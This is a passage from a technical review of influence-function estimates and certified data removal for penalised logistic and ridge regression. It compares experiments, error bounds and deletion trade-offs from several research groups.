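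Koh and colleagues summarised their earlier sweep mainly by rank correlation, for groups of up to a quarter of the data. In their Dogfish sweep, Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the sizes of estimated and actual effects, for groups of at most a twentieth. On Dogfish, a stronger penalty therefore improved both the ranking and the scale of the estimates. But Rubinstein and Hopkins measured only the self-loss, which tends to magnify errors in the weights, so the estimates might have looked better at intermediate penalties for a test prediction. Both sweeps include Dogfish, so together they cover only four datasets, one of which is text.

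Rubinstein and Hopkins varied leverage without changing the penalty setting by drawing random samples of different sizes from the IMDB film reviews. With all 40,000 reviews and 512 features, the average leverage was at most 1.3%, and the influence and rescaled estimates of the self-loss were similar. As the number of reviews fell, the influence estimate became much less accurate, while the rescaled estimate stayed accurate apart from some error in the smallest samples.

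The IMDB result supports the same explanation. Adding examples, like strengthening the penalty, leaves each removed example with a smaller share of the curvature, and influence estimates improved in both experiments. However, more data can improve the estimates without shrinking the weights. A sample of 1,000 reviews would have an average leverage of up to 51%, and lowering that to 1.3% with the penalty alone would leave the model with only about 13 effective degrees of freedom.

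### When influence ranks groups wrongly

For the photographs of cats and dogs, influence estimates failed even to rank groups of training examples by their effect on test predictions, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller effect. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

Koh and colleagues had removed groups five times as large and still found correlations of at least 0.89. Their penalties were stronger and their groups covered a wider range of sizes, which both make ranking easier. The cats-and-dogs result is therefore consistent with theirs, but it shows that rank correlations are not always high on real data.

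The dataset of car and truck pictures has the same number of examples and features as the cat and dog dataset, the same penalty setting, and features from the same network. The average leverage cannot exceed 21% in either dataset. Yet Rubinstein and Hopkins single out only cats and dogs as a dramatic failure of ranking. The number of features per example and the penalty cannot explain a difference between the two.

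A likely reason is how leverage is spread across the examples. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than cars and trucks, with test accuracy of 81% against 93%. Uncertain examples have more curvature weight than confident ones, so groups with different numbers of uncertain examples can need quite different corrections. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not test this explanation directly, but plotting the leverages of each kind of group would be a simple way to do so.

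### Finding a mislabelled image

Influence functions can help to find training examples with wrong labels, whether accidental or malicious. To test this use, Rubinstein and Hopkins took a random test image from the cars-and-trucks data, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set. They trained a model on the enlarged set and estimated how removing the image would change the model's score for it. They repeated this for a number of images and compared the estimates with the results of retraining.

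Influence estimates tended to underestimate the change in the score, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. The score is linear in the weights, so its curvature does not contribute to this error. Mislabelled examples are hard because fitting one often leaves its predicted probability near one half, where the curvature weight is highest.

An underestimate is harmless if the mislabelled image still ranks first. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence rankings to find mislabelled emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels in the Enron spam data, then checked emails in order of their estimated self-loss. This found the flipped labels and restored test accuracy faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

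The danger is greater when someone applies a fixed threshold or tries to avoid detection, because influence most understates the effect of the examples that the model has adjusted most to fit. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe simple attacks of this kind that the rescaled estimate would detect but influence would not. They do not expect rescaling to be a secure defence against attacks in general.

### Large random removals and interacting examples

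In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed random samples of the IMDB reviews. In this test, mentioned earlier, the Newton and doubly rescaled estimates did much better than the influence and plain rescaled estimates. They measured error as the feature-weighted distance between the estimated and retrained weights. The square of this distance is the sum of squared errors in the scores of all the training reviews.

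In the 2025 test on the full IMDB dataset, the influence estimate looked about as good as the rescaled estimate. The two results are compatible. The estimates can agree because no single review has much leverage, and both can be too small because neither accounts for the curvature lost when many reviews are removed together.

A stronger penalty reduces this error only if the total penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed when the reviews are removed. Koh and colleagues define retraining this way, which is the more favourable convention for a penalty sweep.

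Correcting for interactions between the removed examples can also improve influence estimates. Heo and colleagues tested an estimate with this correction on six combinations of dataset and model, including logistic regression and small neural networks. In all six, it tracked the results of retraining substantially better than ordinary influence did. Their correction does not update the Hessian, so outdated curvature is not the only error that matters when groups of examples are removed from the training data of real classifiers.

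### Images compared with text

Influence estimates were not clearly more accurate for either images or text. They underestimated effects on both Dogfish, a set of photographs, and Enron, a set of emails. Both datasets have about one feature per example. For self-loss, the estimates were much more accurate on the full set of IMDB reviews, which has about one feature for every 78 examples, but became less accurate when Rubinstein and Hopkins used fewer reviews. The type of reviews and features stayed the same, so the change must come from the number of examples.

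The penalty makes datasets even harder to compare. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite theoretical work showing that the best penalty per example for prediction grows in proportion to the number of features per example. The cross-validated penalties in the first table partly follow this pattern, with Dogfish and MultiNLI at opposite ends. Having more features per example raises leverage, but the stronger penalty that comes with them lowers it. A comparison that accounts for only one of these factors can easily mistake the other's effect for a difference between images and text. None of these experiments compares image and text datasets matched on both features per example and penalty.

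The datasets also differ in the scale of their features. Effective degrees of freedom would account for this, but they cannot be calculated from the features per example and the penalty setting alone.

The type of data can still have an indirect effect through the features people choose for it. Word counts give every word its own direction, and many words are rare. Suppose a word appears only once in all the Enron emails. With the cross-validated penalty, about 4.1 in total, the email containing it supplies at most 6% of the curvature in the word's direction. If the penalty per example were 0.00001, that share could reach 86%. The 512 features for each IMDB review come from a language model and are not tied to single words, so a rare word is less likely to give a review its own direction.

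## Error guarantees and certified data removal

An error guarantee bounds an estimate's error without retraining, whereas tests on real datasets show only how accurate the estimates were on those datasets. For logistic regression, most guarantees concern the Newton estimate, which subtracts the removed examples' curvature from the Hessian. These guarantees tighten as the L2 penalty grows. They matter most for data deletion, where an operator who updates a model instead of retraining it needs to know how much trace of a person's data could remain in it.

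### A bound with the cube of the curvature

Proposition 1 of Koh and colleagues bounds the error of the Newton estimate. It uses three constants. A unit movement of the weights changes the quantity of interest $f$ by at most $C_f$ and the Hessian of each example's loss by at most $C_H$. No example's gradient at the fitted weights is longer than $C_\ell$. When $k$ of $n$ examples leave,

$$|\text{retraining}-\text{Newton}|\le\frac{n\,k^2\,C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3},$$

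where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's curvature.

Two of the three powers come from the length of the Newton step. The summed gradient of the removed examples has length at most $kC_\ell$, and the step divides it by the curvature, so the step's length is at most $kC_\ell/(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)$. The step would reach the new minimum exactly if the objective were quadratic, but the Hessian of a logistic objective changes along the step by an amount proportional to the step's length. This change multiplies the step, so the gradient left at the end is at most $\tfrac12nC_H$ times the square of the step's length.

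The proof divides by the curvature a last time to convert this leftover gradient into a distance from the minimum, because on a flat objective the minimum can be far away even when the gradient is small. The bound therefore scales with the inverse cube of the total curvature, so doubling the curvature divides the bound by eight.

However, the denominator is too large for a guarantee, because $\sigma_{\min}$ is the eigenvalue for the full dataset at the original weights. Removing examples lowers the curvature, and in logistic regression it falls further if the remaining predictions become more confident. Only the penalty's contribution, $\lambda$, is certain to remain at any weights and after any removal.

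The bound fails for the earlier ten-example logistic model, which has eight positive and two negative labels, when $\lambda=10^{-6}$ and both negative examples are removed. Only the tiny penalty then keeps the weight finite, and retraining moves it from 1.39 to 13.3. The Newton estimate is 2.64, so its error is 10.7, but the bound is only 0.6. Replacing $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ makes the bound valid but raises it to about $2.5\times10^{18}$.

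With a penalty of 1.924 and one negative example removed, the corrected bound is 0.06 and the actual error is 0.0027. The bound is 22 times the error, but it can still be useful when the error is this small.

### Why a penalty chosen for prediction makes the bound useless

Rubinstein and Hopkins object that nobody who cares about predictive accuracy would use a penalty strong enough for such bounds. The penalty per example that predicts best grows in proportion to $d/n$ for $d$ features, so the total penalty $\lambda$ is of order $d$. If the features have unit variance, the data contribute curvature of order $n$ in every direction. A proof that counts only the penalty therefore understates the curvature by a factor of about $n/d$, and this factor is cubed in the bound.

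In their Gaussian setting, the gradients have lengths of about $\sqrt d$, and the whole Hessian changes at a rate of order $n$. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes

$$\frac{k^2\,d\,n}{\lambda^3}\approx\frac{k^2n}{d^2}\qquad\text{when }\lambda\approx d .$$

It increases with $n$, although more data make the real error smaller.

Some earlier proofs require strong curvature only in a region that contains both the original and the retrained weights. This is of limited help because the retrained weights are unknown when the estimate is made. The region therefore has to be large, and for logistic regression a large region includes weights at which the data loss has almost no curvature.

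### Curvature near the Newton estimate is enough

The main theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins requires strong curvature only in a ball of radius $r$ around the Newton estimate, which can be computed without retraining. It assumes that the objective without the removed examples has curvature of at least $c$ in every direction throughout the ball. It also assumes that, at each point along the Newton step, the change in the Hessian multiplied by the step has length at most $a$. If $a/c<r$, the objective has a minimum within $a/c$ of the Newton estimate.

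The proof considers the slope of the objective moving outwards from the Newton estimate at the centre of the ball. The gradient there has norm at most $a$, so the initial slope is at least $-a$ in every direction. Moving a distance $t$ outwards raises the slope by at least $ct$, so the slope is positive beyond a distance of $a/c$. The lowest point in the ball must therefore lie within that distance, and for a convex objective this local minimum is the retrained model.

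For the ten-example model with no penalty ($\lambda=0$), the theorem gives a finite error bound, whereas a bound that relies on $\lambda$ alone would be infinite. Removing one negative example gives a Newton estimate of 1.942, while retraining gives 2.079. Along the step, the curvature of the loss on the nine remaining examples falls from 1.44 to 0.99, which gives $a=0.25$. The curvature stays at or above 0.75 within 0.35 of the estimate. The retrained weight must therefore be within 0.34 of the Newton estimate, and the actual distance is 0.14.

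The full theorem can also use an ellipsoid instead of the ball, to account for curvature that differs by direction. The bound depends on the Hessian's change only through its effect on the Newton step, so a rapid change in an unrelated direction does not weaken it.

### Error rates for Gaussian features

To see how tight the theorem is, Rubinstein and Hopkins applied it to the Gaussian logistic regression described earlier, with $\lambda=0$ and with $k$ and $d$ both far below $\sqrt n$. For random groups, they proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, both for the Newton error and for the gap given in the section on groups:

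$$\text{Newton error}\sim\frac{kd}{n^2},\qquad \text{influence–Newton gap}\sim\frac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)}{n^2}.$$

The table shows these rates for a million examples and 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the older bound at the penalty that favours prediction.

| Examples removed | Movement of the weights | Newton error | Influence–Newton gap | Older bound on the Newton error |
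|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-10}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ | $10^2$ |
| 10 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | $10^4$ |
| 100 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $10^6$ |

For ten removals, the older bound exceeds the Newton error by a factor of $10^{13}$. The penalty would have to be about two million to bring that bound down to $10^{-9}$. The data's curvature is at most about 250,000 in any direction, so a model with that penalty would barely fit the data.

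The gap is easier to interpret as a fraction of how far the weights move, which is of order $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing the gap by this distance gives $(k+d)/n$, where $d/n$ is the average leverage without a penalty and $k/n$ is the fraction of the data removed. With ten removals the gap is about 0.01% of the movement, so even the plain influence estimate is very accurate.

A strong penalty is therefore enough to make the estimates accurate, provided that the total $\lambda$ stays fixed during the removal, but it is not necessary. In this example, a million examples provide all the curvature the estimates need. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the same rates for any penalty per example that stays bounded as $n$ grows, because $\lambda=0$ is the hardest case.

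The penalty can still matter in other settings. When $d$ is comparable to $n$, the ratio $(k+d)/n$ is no longer small, and the influence estimate again depends on something that lowers leverage. The same is true of real data with tight clusters or rare words.

Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups still hold when $k$ and $d$ are as large as a small fraction of $n$. For the worst groups, they expect an additional Newton error of order $k^2d^{3/2}/n^3$. An adversary could cause this error by removing examples that point in the same direction as one retained example. The weights would then move along the retained example's long feature vector, the direction in which its curvature changes fastest.

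### What certified removal requires

Deleting someone's data by updating the weights is harder than estimating the effect of removing it. Guo and colleagues define certified removal as a guarantee that the updated model is hard to distinguish from one trained without the data. For any set of possible models, the probability that the deletion procedure produces one of them must be within a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ of the probability that retraining does. With $\epsilon=1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\epsilon=0.1$ it is 1.1. A relaxed version allows a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

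Weights that are merely close to the retrained ones do not meet this definition. Suppose each training example has a feature that no other example has. A ridge model trained without one of these examples gives that example's feature a weight of exactly zero. If the deletion procedure leaves a weight of 0.000001, the error is negligible for prediction, but the nonzero weight reveals that the example was in the training data.

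Guo and colleagues add noise when they first train the model. They draw a random vector $b$ and add $b^\top\theta$ to the training objective, which shifts its gradient by $b$ at all values of the weights $\theta$. To delete an example, they apply the Newton update. The gradient of the objective without that example is then close to zero, but usually not exactly zero. They call this remaining gradient the gradient residual, $u$.

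The same weights would be an exact solution if the random vector had been $b-u$ instead of $b$, where $u$ is the residual. An observer who does not know $b$ cannot tell whether the weights are an approximate solution for $b$ or an exact one for $b-u$, as long as the noise distribution makes both vectors almost equally likely. A residual with a larger norm requires more noise to hide it.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ in each coordinate, the norm of the residual must not exceed $\tau\epsilon/\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, which is about 2.3 for $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-4}$ and $\tau=10$. Each deletion uses up part of this budget, and the operator has to retrain when it runs out. If deletions happen one at a time, their worst-case bounds add up. Deleting $m$ examples in a single update can use up to about $m^2$ times as much of the budget as deleting one, because the update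 uses one Hessian for the whole batch.

### How the penalty limits the residual

For feature vectors of length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the residual from one deletion is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{(\lambda/n)^2\,(n-1)},$$

where $C$ is the longest possible gradient of an example's loss and $\gamma$ limits how fast the loss's second derivative changes. For logistic regression $C=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac14$, so the numerator is 1. The penalty appears squared, whereas it was cubed in the bound on the weights, because the proof can stop at the leftover gradient without converting it into a distance.

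The next table applies the bound to 10,000 examples with the budget of 2.3.

| Penalty per example ($\lambda/n$) | Worst-case residual per deletion | Deletions before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | More than 200 |

These figures are very pessimistic. The worst case assumes that the penalty supplies all the curvature and that every example lies along the direction of the update. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the actual data. With $v$ for the Newton step and $X_-$ for the features of the remaining examples, the residual is at most

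$$\gamma\,\|X_-\|\,\|v\|\,\|X_-v\| .$$

Here $\|X_-\|$ is the largest singular value of the feature matrix of the remaining examples, and $X_-v$ lists how much the update changes each of their scores. All of these can be computed without retraining. A stronger penalty still lowers the bound by shortening $v$. The curvature of the data also shortens $v$, an effect the worst-case bound leaves out.

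In a test on handwritten digits, the data-dependent bounds were several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case ones, so using them allowed several orders of magnitude more deletions. The true residual was far smaller than even the data-dependent bounds. The size of the update also varied greatly between images, with typical digits producing the smallest updates and oddly shaped ones the largest, so removing the data of people who stand out most would use up the error budget fastest.

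For least squares, the Newton update reaches the retrained weights exactly, so the remaining gradient is zero and removal is perfect ($\epsilon=0$) without noise at any positive penalty. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, updating a ridge model with the influence estimate instead leaves a gradient of $hrx$, where $h$ is the removed example's leverage, $r$ its residual and $x$ its feature vector. Noise would be needed to mask this gradient, even though ridge regression has an exact deletion formula.

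### What the deletions cost in accuracy

Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off with a logistic regression model trained to distinguish the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. Raising the penalty made the residual smaller, which allowed more deletions before retraining, but a very strong penalty dominated the loss and reduced test accuracy. Adding more noise also allowed more deletions but reduced accuracy. An update took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training.

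A larger test used LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene, with 100,000 images per class. A network trained on public images supplied the features, so data had to be removed only from the linear classifiers on top of it. A model that supported no deletions had a test accuracy of 88.6%, while one that supported more than 10,000 deletions (1% of the data) at $\epsilon=1$ had an accuracy of 83.3%. The error rate therefore rose from 11.4% to 16.7%, an increase of almost half.

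For text, Guo and colleagues used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with features from the language model RoBERTa. The ordinary model reached 89.0% accuracy, and they report that a small loss of accuracy again allowed a large number of deletions. An update took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for training.

Guo and colleagues changed both the penalty and the amount of noise between points on the trade-off curve, so the fall in accuracy on LSUN cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Separating the two effects would require a comparison that held the noise fixed. That comparison would also show whether tighter bounds, which reduce the need for both, could recover most of the lost accuracy.

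Retraining the LSUN classifiers took 124 seconds, while a certified-removal update took 0.48 seconds. Handling 10,000 requests one by one would take about two weeks with retraining and 80 minutes with updates. But an operator who could collect the requests and retrain once a day would need only two minutes of training a day and would avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with certified removal. Certified removal makes more sense when deletions have to take effect immediately or when training requires far more compute.

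### One Newton step or two

The analysis by Guo and colleagues suits models with many more examples than features. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the number of features $p$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$. The same researchers proposed Newfluence, and they use much the same setting here, with each feature vector scaled to a length of about 1.

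They also change the certificate to allow it to fail on a small fraction of datasets, because a guarantee for every dataset can require unlimited noise. They add the noise directly to the updated weights. If these are within a distance $\rho$ of the retrained weights, they draw a noise vector with a random direction and a density proportional to $e^{-\epsilon\|b\|/\rho}$. This version of the Laplace distribution satisfies the certificate without the extra failure probability $\delta$.

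The difficulty is that the noise vector typically has length about $p\rho/\epsilon$. Each feature is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the noise changes the score of a new example by about $p\rho/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$. In simulations with one deletion, the error after a single Newton step shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$. If $p$ is proportional to $n$, the effect of the noise on the score therefore stays the same size as $n$ grows.

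A second Newton step starts much closer to the answer, so it reduces the error much further. Zou and colleagues prove that after two steps the error is at most of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and in their simulations it was even smaller, of order $n^{-3/2}$. The noise then becomes negligible as the dataset grows. Typical scores are of order 1. For 10,000 examples, 10,000 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the noise would shift a typical score by about 10 after one step and by at most 0.1 after two.

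Their simulations of ridge logistic regression are consistent with this. The noise needed for one step removed information that the model should have kept, but with two steps the model's losses stayed close to those of the retrained model.

A single Newton step is still accurate enough for most purposes other than certified removal. Deleting one example moves the weights by a distance of order 1 in these units, so an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ is a small fraction of the effect. This rate also matches the one that Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture for larger models, once the units are converted. Certified removal requires greater accuracy because the noise vector has to be roughly $p/\epsilon$ times as long as the error it masks.

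The claim that one step is insufficient depends on this kind of noise. Gaussian noise strong enough to hide the same error has a length proportional to $\sqrt p$ instead of $p$, but it reintroduces the failure probability $\delta$. By the same rough calculation, with $\delta=10^{-4}$, it would shift a score by about 0.4 after one step in the example above, and this shift would get smaller as the dataset grew. The claim also rests partly on simulations, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the one-step error but no matching lower limit.

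Two steps are enough when the number of deletions stays fixed as $n$ grows. If the number of deletions grows with $n$, the theory may require more steps, and it applies only when that number is much smaller than $n^{1/3}$.

Zou and colleagues also explain why one step always seemed to be enough under an earlier guarantee, published by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues in 2021. That guarantee divides by the cube of the minimum curvature of each example's penalised loss. Without the penalty, a single example's loss has curvature in only one direction, so the minimum is just the penalty per example, which is of order $1/n$ in the proportional setting. For one deletion, the bound on the error then grows like $n$ instead of shrinking. Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same weakness in the older bounds. It matters in practice here because a deletion method must add enough noise to cover the bound, even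 if the real error is tiny.

### A stronger penalty changes the model

Raising the penalty makes influence estimates more accurate at a price that ridge regression shows exactly. Take a direction in which the data supply curvature $s$, and an example that supplies a share $q$ of it and has no features in other directions. With a penalty of $\lambda$,

$$\text{leverage}=q\,\frac{s}{s+\lambda},\qquad \text{fitted weight}=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\times\text{unpenalised weight}.$$

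The relative error of the influence estimate equals the example's leverage, and the L2 penalty shrinks the leverage and the weight by the same factor. If an example supplies 30% of the curvature in one direction, a penalty that reduces the error from 30% to 3% also shrinks the weight in that direction to a tenth of its size.

Stronger L2 regularisation can be worthwhile in directions where the data add little curvature to the loss, because the unpenalised weights in those directions are often mostly noise. Beyond a certain point, increasing it further still improves the influence estimates but makes the model underfit real patterns.

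To explain an existing model, it is better to improve the estimate, with a Newton step or the rescaled estimate, than to refit the model with a stronger penalty. Estimates for the refitted model may be accurate, but they describe that model, in which different examples may matter most. In the earlier comparison of removing nine examples out of ten with removing nine out of 100, a penalty of 90 reversed which removal had the larger true effect.

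An operator who expects deletion requests can take them into account when choosing the L2 penalty before training. It may be right to deploy a somewhat less accurate model if training examples can be removed from it quickly. However, the loss of accuracy affects every prediction, including those made before anyone requests a deletion.
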